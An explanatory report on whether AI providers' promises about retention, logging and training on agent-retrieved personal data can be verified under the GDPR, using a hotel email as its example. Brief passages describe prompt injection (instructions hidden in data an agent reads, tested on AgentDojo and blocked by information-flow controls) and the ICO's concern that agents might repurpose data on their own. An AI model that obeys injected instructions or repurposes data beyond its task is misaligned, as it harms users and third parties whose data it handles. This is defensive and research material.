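# Can purpose limits on the data AI agents retrieve be verified?

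## What purpose limitation requires and what checking it would involve

Under purpose limitation, a rule of data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. AI agents make this rule harder to uphold. An agent is an AI system built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as search, email or a database. During a routine task, it may read many messages that nobody typed into it. These messages, which are retrieved data, are held at least briefly on the computers of the provider (the company that runs the model or the agent service), and outsiders can see very little of what happens to them there.

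Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents and similar tools could reach. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, those companies committed not to do so. The DPC is the lead supervisor under EU law for many of the largest technology firms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It told the companies that training on private communications is unlawful and a serious intrusion on both users and non-users. Several companies also made commitments about health data and other sensitive categories, and talks about those continue.

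The Data Protection Commission promised to work to see the companies' commitments upheld and to take further action where necessary, but it named no company and described no method of checking. It does have some record of changing companies' plans. After the regulator raised concerns, Meta told it in June 2024 that it would pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. But getting a company to announce a change of plan doesn't establish that no private mail then entered its training data. The regulator's supervision of AI is also voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

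### The rules as they stand

The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in a manner incompatible with them. New uses are allowed. Incompatible ones are not, and Article 6(4) contains the test for telling them apart. Unless the person concerned has consented to the new use, or a law provides for it, the company must weigh at least these factors:

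- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, with particular care for "special category" data such as health
- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards in place, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

There is no formula for combining them, and two competent lawyers can run the same facts through the list and disagree.

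Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation rule, lets a company keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. Because the rule sets no fixed time limit, a company with a broader purpose can justify keeping data longer.

Article 5(2), on accountability, requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) to comply with all of these principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. This sensibly places the burden of proof on the controller, so a provider cannot answer a regulator by pointing out that nobody has found a violation. The article sets no standard of evidence, so a folder of policies and a cryptographic proof could both count as attempts at demonstration.

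These rules have not changed in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that this should happen in February. Parliament approved a simplification of the EU's AI Act in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), but that is a separate measure.

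The proposals do affect training, though. According to Rudl, the member states would let companies train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent, while keeping people's right to object. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their text also contains safeguards meant to allow the use of sensitive data in training. In a note on Article 5(1)(b), the presidency of the Council of the EU proposes that scientific research count as a compatible purpose without a further compatibility test. That would give companies a reason to describe model training as research, and much would then depend on how the law defines research.

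The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the proposed AI article as making almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful by default. noyb opposes the proposal, and the text is still under negotiation. If something close to it passes, the Irish regulator's position that training on private mail breaches the GDPR probably becomes harder to defend, and people would have to rely on the companies' commitments for some of the protection the statute now provides. Fewer uses would be forbidden, but checking compliance would be as hard as it is now.

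### What regulators say about agents

Two regulators published views on agents early in 2026, and both left large parts of the subject open. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described its January report as "early thoughts". The February guidance from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, is for organisations that deploy agents and does not cover household use.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January report, warns against defining purposes too broadly. Agents are useful because they do things that nobody planned in detail, so an organisation that has to state its purposes in advance is tempted to make them broad enough to cover whatever the agent might do. This would make verification pointless, because if the stated purpose is "to assist the user and improve our services", hardly any use of a retrieved email would violate it. The ICO's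 answer is to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, in development and in operation. It also tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful in future.

People the ICO consulted disagreed about how tightly to limit an agent's access to data. Many wanted granular controls, with the user or organisation choosing in advance what an agent may open for a given purpose. Others preferred wider access from the start, arguing that an agent with more context learns and performs better. The ICO does not really settle the dispute, but it insists on a justifiable reason for each access.

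It also raises the possibility that future agents will themselves repurpose information collected for another reason. A provider could then break its promises about how data is used without any employee deciding to, so even a sincere statement from its privacy team would be weak evidence of compliance.

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is the more detailed of the two on memory. The agency distinguishes the working memory an agent uses to do its job from the logs people use to manage the agent. Working memory is short-term when it lasts for one run of a task, and long-term when it carries over between sessions, for instance as a user profile that the agent keeps updating. An organisation can keep all of this in a single store and let the agent pick out what it needs, or it can divide the store by activity, case and user, so that what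 the agent learned during one task is unavailable during another. The AEPD asks organisations to consider dividing memory in this way, setting fixed retention periods for each category of data, and providing a way to switch persistent memory off. It adds in a footnote that switching memory off is different from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place.

The AEPD also discusses purpose using the example of travel bookings. If an agent inside an organisation takes over bookings from an administrator and uses the same services, the processing of personal data is the same as before. Using an agent is not a purpose in itself. The situation changes when an outside company supplies the model or the whole agent. That company would normally be a processor, handling data on the controller's behalf, but it may want to use the data for its own purposes, such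 as retraining language models. The AEPD accepts that this can sometimes be lawful, but the organisation must still look into it, and must inform people before it uses data it already holds for a new purpose.

### One hotel email, five uses

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a hotel booking for two to the following weekend. The agent searches the user's mailbox and opens the hotel's confirmation, which lists the check-in time, a refrigerator in the room for the companion's insulin, and parking instructions. The agent needs the dates and the booking number. It probably also needs to know about the refrigerator, since the new booking should include one. But the mention of insulin reveals the medical condition of the companion, who has no account with the agent's provider and may not know that an agent is involved.

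The GDPR exempts the user's side of a private errand like this, but not the company that supplies the tool. That leaves the question of what the company may do with the email.

Finishing the task needs no compatibility test, because the agent opened the email to move the booking. The user wanted the agent to pass on the refrigerator request, and the companion would expect it to. But if the agent writes "partner needs insulin storage" into long-term memory for use on later trips, that is no longer obviously part of moving this booking.

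Suppose the booking fails and an engineer opens the record of the run to find out why. This use is closely linked to the original purpose, the user would hardly be surprised by it, and the consequences for the companion are slight if the engineer fixes the fault and the provider deletes the record after a few days. Masking the health detail would also help. The argument weakens quickly if the provider keeps every record for a year in case something breaks.

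Abuse monitoring is further removed from the user's request. A provider scans agent traffic for fraud or malicious code, and the hotel email is scanned along with other traffic. The scan doesn't help the user change a booking, though it protects the service that makes the booking possible. The AEPD accepts that agent systems involve cybersecurity processing, and that legitimate interest can cover this processing if it is necessary, proportionate and used only for cybersecurity. An automatic scan that keeps nothing seems easy to defend on those terms. But if the scanner flags the email by mistake, a human reviewer may read about the insulin, and the provider may keep the message far longer than the booking required. Whether abuse monitoring passes the compatibility test depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

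A provider could use "product improvement" to describe many different activities, and whether they are compatible with the original purpose depends on the activity. Counting how often the agent misreads check-in dates is fairly harmless, since the result contains no information about the companion, and under Article 5(1)(b) statistical work counts as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. Having staff read hotel emails to decide whether travellers would buy medical insurance is harder to justify as compatible, because it has little connection to the booking, the data concerns health, and the consequences could affect the companion directly.

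Training does worst under the test because it does not help with the booking, the companion has no relationship with the provider, and the email is both private correspondence and health data. A trained model might also reproduce details from the email, and removing one message's influence from a finished model is far harder than deleting a file. Pseudonymisation offers limited protection, because a hotel, a date and a medical need can identify a person without a name. The user's consent is not enough either, because the user cannot consent for the companion. The Data Protection Commission treats training on private communications as flatly non-compliant. The Spanish AEPD is less firm about retraining in general, but its guidance does not specifically address private mail.

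People can reasonably disagree about the middle three. All five uses can start from the same stored file, which is a problem for a verifier (whoever checks the promise, whether a user, deployer, auditor, researcher or regulator). A product team can mine the same record that an engineer opened earlier to repair a failed booking. Purpose depends on people's intentions and an organisation's procedures, so a verifier cannot determine it by inspecting a disk.

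### Four claims inside one promise

To get anywhere, a verifier has to exchange the promise about purposes for claims about events. "We use your data only to complete your task" breaks down into at least these:

1. The provider does not retain the email: no copy outlives the task, or an agreed number of days after it.
2. The provider does not log the email: its content does not enter the records that the system writes about its own operation.
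3. The provider does not train on the email.
4. The provider does not use the email in any other way.

Logging is strictly a form of retention, but it is listed separately because different software does it, often automatically, and because a company can delete the user's visible history in good faith while the text remains in a diagnostic record. Zero data retention is a contractual setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts and outputs after answering. It mainly concerns the first two claims and usually has exceptions.

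One of these claims can also be true while another is false. A provider can keep an email for years without training on it, or train on it and then delete it. In the second case, a search for copies would find nothing, but the third claim would still be false. Early deletion helps only by removing material that could be misused later.

Even that help has a gap because of derived data, which is anything the provider makes from the retrieved data, such as summaries, memories, labels, feedback scores or synthetic text. A one-line note that this customer's partner needs insulin storage repeats almost none of the original message's wording but keeps most of its sensitive information. A promise that covers "your emails" but not derived data would let the provider keep that note.

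The fourth claim is the hardest to check. The first three each describe something a checker could look for, but "any other way" has no boundary, and nobody can test for a use they have not thought of. The claim becomes checkable only if the provider lists the permitted uses and treats every other use as a breach, which is why the ICO's complaint about broad purposes matters so much in practice.

### Why one copy disproves a claim and a clean search does not prove it

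The retention claim is that, at every moment after the deadline, no disk, backup, cache or vendor account holds a copy of the hotel email or anything made from it. A single surviving copy is enough to refute this. Inspecting many disks and finding no copy does not prove it, because there could be one on a disk nobody inspected.

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Say a provider has 1,000 data stores, exactly one of which holds the email, and a verifier inspects 100 at random. The chance of missing the copy is 90 per cent. More generally, let *p* be the verifier's initial probability that the provider complies, and *d* the probability that the check would catch a violation if there were one. If the check never accuses a compliant provider, then after a clean result the probability of compliance is

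*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

Starting from even odds, a check with *d* = 0.1 raises the probability to only about 53 per cent, while one with *d* = 0.9 raises it to about 91 per cent. Certainty would need *d* = 1, a check that cannot miss. The verifier usually does not know *d*. In the example, it came from a list of 1,000 stores that the provider supplied.

Disproof is easier but still requires care. A copy found on day three does not contradict a promise to delete within thirty days. The hotel and the user's mailbox also hold copies of the email, so if the insulin detail surfaces somewhere unexpected, the verifier must first rule out a leak from either of them. Real checks also produce false positives, wrongly flagging some compliant cases as violations. The asymmetry therefore holds for a copy that the verifier can firmly trace to the provider, but not for every suspicious result.

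A verifier could in principle inspect what a system retains today, but can check a finished training run only indirectly, from its records or the behaviour of the resulting model. Positive assurance, where it is possible at all, has to come from knowing how the system works. For example, if the software that handled the email had no means of writing it anywhere, nobody needs to search every disk for a copy.

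### Whose records the verifier believes

Which evidence counts depends on how far the verifier trusts the provider. Some verifiers accept that the provider's records are genuine and complete, and check whether they match the promise. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a review of this kind by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which examined LinkedIn's documentation in detail and had extensive direct contact with the company, then raised risks and made recommendations. Such a review can catch a retention period that nobody has justified or a purpose that is too vague, and this one took place before the training began. It would not expose a company whose records misstated what it did.

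Where the risk to people is serious enough, the AEPD wants organisations that deploy other companies' agents to gather evidence beyond the formal paperwork, by running tests and studying incidents that other customers have reported. The GDPR also gives these organisations the right to audit their processors. A deployer that does all this has better evidence than one that has only read the contract, but most of that evidence still comes from the provider's own systems.

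A verifier who does not trust the records needs evidence that would look different if the provider were lying. That could be a hardware signature that the provider cannot forge, a marker planted in an email that later turns up where it should not, or a mathematical proof about a training run. Each of these replaces trust in the provider with trust in something else, such as a chip manufacturer or a statistical assumption. A verifier can distrust the records without accusing the provider of dishonesty, because large companies lose track of their own data, and an honest provider's records can look complete while omitting a backup it has forgotten.

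The companion in the hotel example is the least able to check the provider's compliance. She has no contract with the provider and no audit rights, and she may never learn that the agent read about her, a situation the ICO calls "invisible processing". The GDPR entitles her to ask the provider what data it holds on her, but the provider runs that search itself. If it files the email under the user's account, a search for the companion's name may miss it.

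## Where retrieved data goes inside an agent system

The hotel email reaches the agent as text, and almost every program that handles the text can keep a copy. The number of companies that end up with one depends on who runs those programs. When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, OpenAI runs nearly everything beyond the mailbox. A travel company might instead build its own booking agent, rent the language model from a provider such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and buy other pieces elsewhere. The travel company is then the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent on its own or its customers' data. This section follows the second arrangement because it produces more copies.

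### From the mailbox to the model

An agent opens a mailbox through a tool server, a program that holds the user's permission to read the mail and hands over messages on request. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The server may be run by the mail company, the travel company, or a third firm the user has never heard of. It needs the email for only a fraction of a second, but servers commonly log the requests they handle. If a developer turned on detailed logging to diagnose a fault and forgot to turn it off, the log contains whole emails. The agent's search may also return five messages when the agent needs only one.

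The travel company's agent software then runs a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. In the usual design the model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends the email again each time. If moving the booking takes twelve more calls after the agent opens the email, the provider receives the insulin detail twelve times, and a single call under a looser retention rule is enough to leave a copy. The software usually also saves the transcript in a database so that the task can resume after a crash.

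On the provider's machines, the transcript becomes the model's context, the material the model can draw on while it answers. Processing a long transcript from scratch at every step is wasteful, so providers cache the intermediate numbers and reuse them. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps these numbers and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text) in memory for a set period, then promptly deletes them. Anthropic doesn't count this as storing the prompt, which seems fair for a copy that never reaches a disk. Still, the cache outlasts the answer, and researchers have detected such caches from outside by timing a model's replies.

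### Copies for monitoring, repair and improvement

Some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, so a provider may keep recent traffic for its automated scanners. Anthropic does this for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its staff cannot read this data by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open conversations that the scanners flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. When a customer uses the same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company, so a verifier who has only Anthropic's records would not find it.

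Agent memory is a separate store. If the agent saves a note about the companion's need so that it can use it on later trips, whichever company runs the memory keeps the note, usually until someone deletes it. Customers store the data themselves when they use Anthropic's memory tool, whereas OpenAI stores ChatGPT's memory.

Engineers debug an agent by reading traces, step-by-step records of a run that often include every prompt and tool result. Many deployers send traces to an outside monitoring firm. Anthropic offers an export feature for this purpose and notes that the receiving service's retention rules and access controls apply to the data after delivery. The travel company's contract with Anthropic does not cover that copy.

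The agent may also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own context and transcript, or call outside tools. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may share relevant parts of the conversation with a connected app, along with relevant memories if the user has memory on. The app may also receive the user's IP address and approximate location. The agent can use details from the conversation in a web search, so a search company could receive a query like "hotels with room fridge for insulin". Each recipient handles the data it receives under its own terms.

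Backups copy whatever is in the databases at the time. A record deleted from the live system normally stays in older backups until they expire, which may take weeks or months.

Feedback creates a longer-lasting record. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user of the company's consumer products clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. The stored record excludes raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) but includes any text that someone copied into the chat. Both feedback and ordinary conversations can end up in a training set, and a model trained on them is the final copy of the data and the hardest to reverse.

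| Copy | Who holds it | How long it normally lasts | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server and its logs | Mail company, deployer or a third firm | Moments in memory; logs for as long as the operator chooses | The operator's engineers |
| Agent software's transcript | Deployer, or provider if it hosts the agent | Often until someone deletes it | Deployer's staff, some administrators |
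| Model context | Provider or cloud company | One call | Normally nobody |
| Inference cache | Provider or cloud company | Usually minutes to hours | Normally nobody |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Provider, cloud company or customer | 30 days for the newest Claude models; up to 2 years if flagged | Approved reviewers |
| Agent memory | Provider or deployer | Until someone deletes it | The user, and apps that receive it |
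| Debugging trace | Deployer or monitoring firm | Whatever period the holder sets | Engineers at either company |
| Sub-agents and outside tools | Each tool's operator | The operator's own terms | The operator's staff |
| Backups | Every company above that keeps a database | Often weeks or months | Administrators who can restore them |
| Feedback record | Provider | Up to 5 years at Anthropic | Research and product staff |
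| Training set and model | Provider | Years; no expiry for what the model learned | Training staff, possibly the model's users |

Even careful companies will sometimes keep a copy too long somewhere along this chain. If the store in each of the eleven rows independently had a 2 per cent chance of keeping a copy past its deadline, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20 per cent. These figures are invented and real failures are not independent, but a promise about the whole chain is less likely to be kept than a promise about any one store.

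### What the providers say about training

On personal ChatGPT plans, the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. But OpenAI promises not to train its "generalized models" on data taken directly from connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive accounts, or on derivations of that data. The promise does not cover conversations that users submit as feedback, material they paste or upload, or anything "included in ChatGPT's response".

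The last exception matters a lot for an agent. Suppose ChatGPT finishes the booking and reports, "I've asked the hotel for a fridge for your partner's insulin." That sentence is part of the response, so if the user has left the training setting on, OpenAI's terms appear to allow training on it, even though the original email remains off limits. If the setting is off, OpenAI commits not to train on app data, even where it appears in a conversation. But a user who has opted out may still release the entire conversation for training by clicking thumbs up.

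Anthropic's consumer terms also exclude raw connector content from training unless someone copies it directly into the conversation. They include data that the company collects through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. So if a user allows training, the hotel email is excluded when Claude fetches it through a mail connector, but may be included when Claude reads it on a webmail page. The companion's privacy interest is the same in both cases. Anthropic also reserves the right to use flagged conversations to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user's training setting.

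Google more openly leaves it to users to keep confidential data out of training. Its *About personalization with Connected Apps* advises people not to connect an app to Google's assistant, Gemini, if the app contains personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want Google to use for training. Google also describes steps to reduce personal information before training. Most mailboxes contain something confidential, so few people would connect theirs if they followed the advice literally.

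Business customers get better terms. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education workspaces or its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic promises API customers that it never trains on retained data without their express permission. The treatment of the hotel email therefore depends on whether the user booked through a personal account or an employer's. The companion did not choose which account was used. The Data Protection Commission reminded people in December of their right to opt out of training, but she has no account in which to do so.

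### Dots and Muse

OpenAI and Meta both released always-on personal agents in 2026 and promote their privacy. When OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, chief executive Sam Altman promised a new standard of confidentiality. Mark Zuckerberg had earlier presented Meta's Muse as designed for privacy and security from the start, according to Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026). A verifier has nothing to test in either slogan because neither includes a retention period or a rule about training.

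A dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Since 2 December it can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the sign-in once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). This adds places to look for the hotel email, including the dot's browser and any files it saves. The route may matter too, because OpenAI's Gmail promise covers data "directly from connected Google apps", and it isn't obvious that webmail opened in a dot's own browser counts. Xcelcor tells users to check whether their settings let OpenAI train its models on the dot's work.

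The ICO used almost the same words to announce voluntary monitoring schemes for Muse on 24 November and for dots on 2 December, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*.

### Retention periods and zero data retention

Thirty days is the retention period that comes up most often, but at both OpenAI and Anthropic it starts only when the user deletes a chat, which many people never do. OpenAI says it removes a deleted consumer chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period for deletion from its back-end systems.

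Anthropic keeps some records much longer. If its scanners flag an organisation's chat as a violation, it keeps the content for up to two years and the scanners' scores for up to seven. It also stores transcripts from apps such as Claude Code and Cowork for six years by default if the organisation uses its compliance interface, which gives administrators access to staff records. If an employee moved a hotel booking in one of those sessions, the companion's medical need could stay on file into the 2030s.

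Zero data retention is the strongest setting on offer, and it is for business customers. Anthropic's version rules out storage "at rest", meaning on disk, and covers the basic message interface and many features. It does not cover several that an agent is likely to use:

- the MCP connector, through which Claude can reach outside tool servers
- Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them (customers who host the agents themselves hold the transcripts)
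- code execution, whose containers keep data for up to 30 days
- uploaded files, which last until deletion or a set expiry
- batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days

The arrangement doesn't cover websites or third-party tools either. So the travel company could have a valid zero-retention contract while its agent fetched the email through a feature the contract excludes.

Under zero data retention, Anthropic's API accepts requests that use ineligible features, and Anthropic treats each such call as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. Under a separate arrangement for US health data, the API blocks most ineligible features by rejecting any request that uses them. A developer who adds a connector under zero data retention gets no error message. To know whether zero data retention applied to a given email, a deployer has to check which features each call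 used, as well as whether the contract was in force.

OpenAI's version also keeps some data, despite its name. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. That exception would not apply to a hotel confirmation, but it means the system can write customer content to storage, and a verifier has to take OpenAI's word for how rarely it does so. Apple designed its private cloud service to keep no user data after a response, so its claim covers how the machines work as well as what the contract promises.

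### How a sincere promise can fail

A provider that intends to keep its promises may still have to retain the email, because others, such as courts, can require it to. The clearest case is the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode both users' deletions and OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule. It covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts.

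OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Because of the order, a chat that a user deleted in early June would still have been stored in July. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the news publishers had identified. OpenAI still warns in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that recent legal developments may affect retention for some services.

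The exemption for zero-retention traffic is probably the most useful part of the episode for a verifier. OpenAI had no stored logs of that traffic to preserve. A promise to delete data later holds only if nobody intervenes first, so a system that never writes the email to disk is safer than one that deletes it on schedule. A court could still, in principle, order a company to start recording.

Safety monitoring has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. The customer may not know that a mistaken flag has put an email under a different retention rule.

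Another weak point is fallback routing. Deployers often send requests through a gateway, software that redirects them to a second supplier when the first is overloaded or returns an error. The second supplier's terms then apply. Anthropic's own rules could trigger this, because the API returns an error if an organisation with zero data retention calls Claude Fable 5 without the required retention setting. If the travel company has configured its gateway to retry every failed request elsewhere, the gateway will send the hotel email to the next supplier on its list, which may store it for a month even though Anthropic has kept its promise.

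Companies also change their terms. Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer chats. That year it gave users until 28 September to decide whether to allow it, and said it would keep data for five years for those who didn't opt out, as TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. For business customers, the 30-day rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026, and zero data retention stopped being available by default for the company's best models.

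Anthropic explains the June change in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It argues that scanning each request and discarding it at once cannot catch attackers who spread their work over many sessions and accounts, or who use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult to accept, so Anthropic decided to let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while its automated systems scan it. The rollout was due to start in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero data retention on the Fable models, but Anthropic may withdraw the option, according to its *Covered Models*.

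OpenAI is testing a similar design, called Private Safety Processing, in which its staff would receive the category and severity of an alert but no customer content. Both designs improve things for a bank that worries about its supplier. They help the companion less, because the travel company now holds her medical detail in a monitoring store for some period. She has no more access to that store than to Anthropic's.

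### When the email is gone but its contents are not

Suppose every stop in the chain deletes the hotel email on time, but the agent has already written itself a note for future trips. It had read about insulin and medical storage, confused two treatments, and recorded "companion needs dialysis". The note is derived data, and it is worse than the original because it is both sensitive and false. Even a search for "insulin" would miss it.

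Such a note can remain after the agent loses access to its source. According to OpenAI, disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops future access through that connection but doesn't automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories. The user has to remove each separately, and may not know that the memory exists. ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with other connected apps. A restaurant service could therefore learn about the dialysis months later, from an agent that no longer has access to the mailbox, and would hold the information under its own privacy policy.

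Other derived data is harder for a user to recognise. A company that indexes its staff's files for an agent creates a second, searchable version of them, and OpenAI notes that an administrator's index can keep running for other authorised users after one employee disconnects. Safety scores are also derived data. Under Anthropic's retention periods for flagged business chats, a score can be kept for five years after the company has deleted the text, when nobody can reread the email to check whether the score was correct.

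OpenAI's Gmail promise restricts training on derived data, with the exceptions above, but does not limit how long that data can be kept. The software can delete a derived note along with its source only if it recorded which email the note came from when the agent wrote it. Otherwise, the provider can fully honour a request to erase the hotel email and still keep the note "companion needs dialysis".

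## Software that enforces a purpose while the agent works

Software can record what a program does with the hotel email, but not why it does so. Enforcing purpose limitation automatically therefore requires a definition of purpose based on things a machine can observe. Computer scientists were working on this problem long before AI agents existed.

### What counts as a purpose

The simplest approach is to label the data. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li attach one or more intended uses to each data element. Suppose a travel company labels the companion's medical need "booking". If every query must declare a purpose, the database can return the field to a booking query and withhold it from a marketing query. This works as long as the declarations are true, but the training team's software could get the data by declaring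 "booking".

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, pointed out that earlier enforcement methods all assumed that someone had already matched actions to purposes by intuition. They proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The action doesn't have to succeed or be strictly necessary. For example, a doctor who needs one of two equally good specialists still consults the chosen one for the purpose of treatment. But if the plan would work equally well without the action, the action was not for that purpose.

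They put this into mathematics with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. In each state *q* the planner picks an action *a*, which earns a reward *r*(*q*, *a*) and leads to a next state *q′* with probability *t*(*q*, *a*, *q′*). The reward measures how well the action serves one particular purpose. The value of following a plan from state *q* is

*V*(*q*) = *r*(*q*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *t*(*q*, *a*, *q′*) *V*(*q′*),

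where *a* is the action the plan prescribes in *q*, the sum runs over all possible next states, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Someone who acts only for that purpose will follow a plan with the highest possible value and no superfluous steps. An auditor can work out every sequence of actions such a person might produce and compare them with the log.

In their example, a physician X-rays a patient and then sends the record to a private practice that he owns. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise he needs the practice's special test, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the X-ray was clear, sending the record only delayed the diagnosis. No optimal plan for treatment includes that step, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was best for both the patient and the physician's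 income, so the auditor cannot tell from the log which motive he had.

The same problem arises with the hotel email. Suppose the log shows that the agent's software opened the confirmation, saved the transcript and changed the booking. Software working purely for the user would save the transcript so that it could resume after a crash, but an engineer would also want it for debugging, and a team might collect it as training data. A copy made after the hotel had confirmed the change is more suspicious, because it could no longer help the booking. Under a rule of "only for the booking", an auditor could call that copy a violation. If the policy also allows debugging, that could explain the late copy. The ICO's objection to broad purposes therefore also applies when auditors read logs.

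Tschantz and colleagues conclude that proving compliance with an "only for" rule is "practically impossible", because some other purpose can nearly always explain the same actions. Compliance with a "not for" rule is easier to prove. If no plan for training a model would include the logged actions, the company has complied with "not for training". But the auditor has to consider everything that could have happened given the log, so if the log omits some copying, the auditor can't tell whether the company complied.

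Training also shows why defining purpose by actions is awkward, since the objectionable part is what someone does with information they already hold. A follow-up paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013), defines purpose for the use of information, with a version of the model that explicitly represents what the planner knows.

### Labels that travel with the data

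Information-flow control tracks where data goes, without assessing motives. The software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from it, and checks the label before data leaves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels back to work from 1976, but their use in AI agents is recent.

Microsoft's Fides is a good example. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it as a planner, the part of an agent that decides when to call the model and which tools to use. One kind of Fides label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the user and the hotel may read the hotel email, and the user and an employer may read the user's work calendar. Then a note based on both has the label

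{user, hotel} ∩ {user, employer} = {user}.

Before each tool call, Fides checks that everyone who would receive the information is on its list of allowed recipients. The agent could send the refrigerator request to the hotel, but Fides would block a web search for "hotels with room fridge for insulin" because the search company is not on the email's list. Another kind of label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, which lets Fides prevent a stranger's email from triggering a consequential action.

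Labels spread quickly because Fides gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model read. It does this because nobody can reliably tell which part of its input a language model used. Once the agent has read both the email and the calendar, it can't send anything to the hotel, including the new dates, so the data is secure but the user still has no booking.

Fides avoids this by hiding data from the planner. It stores the calendar in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. If the planner needs information from the calendar, it can query a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no to "Is the user free from 11 to 13 December?" The label also records the answer's format, so a company can write a policy that allows a yes or no where it would block free text.

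Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. With suitable policies switched on, Fides stopped every attack. It completed 8 per cent more tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement. Both models are now old. The tests measured protection from attackers, so they provide little evidence about whether a company sticks to its own stated purposes.

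The paper also acknowledges a gap in the guarantee. Fides enforces explicit secrecy, meaning that protected data cannot flow directly to someone who may not read it, but someone who watches the agent's choices can still learn from them. For example, if the agent opens a pharmacy locator only when an email mentions medicine, anyone who sees that call can guess that a traveller needs medicine. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this by requiring that two inputs differing only in protected details lead to the same visible result. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because, after using a tool that might read something confidential, the agent could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

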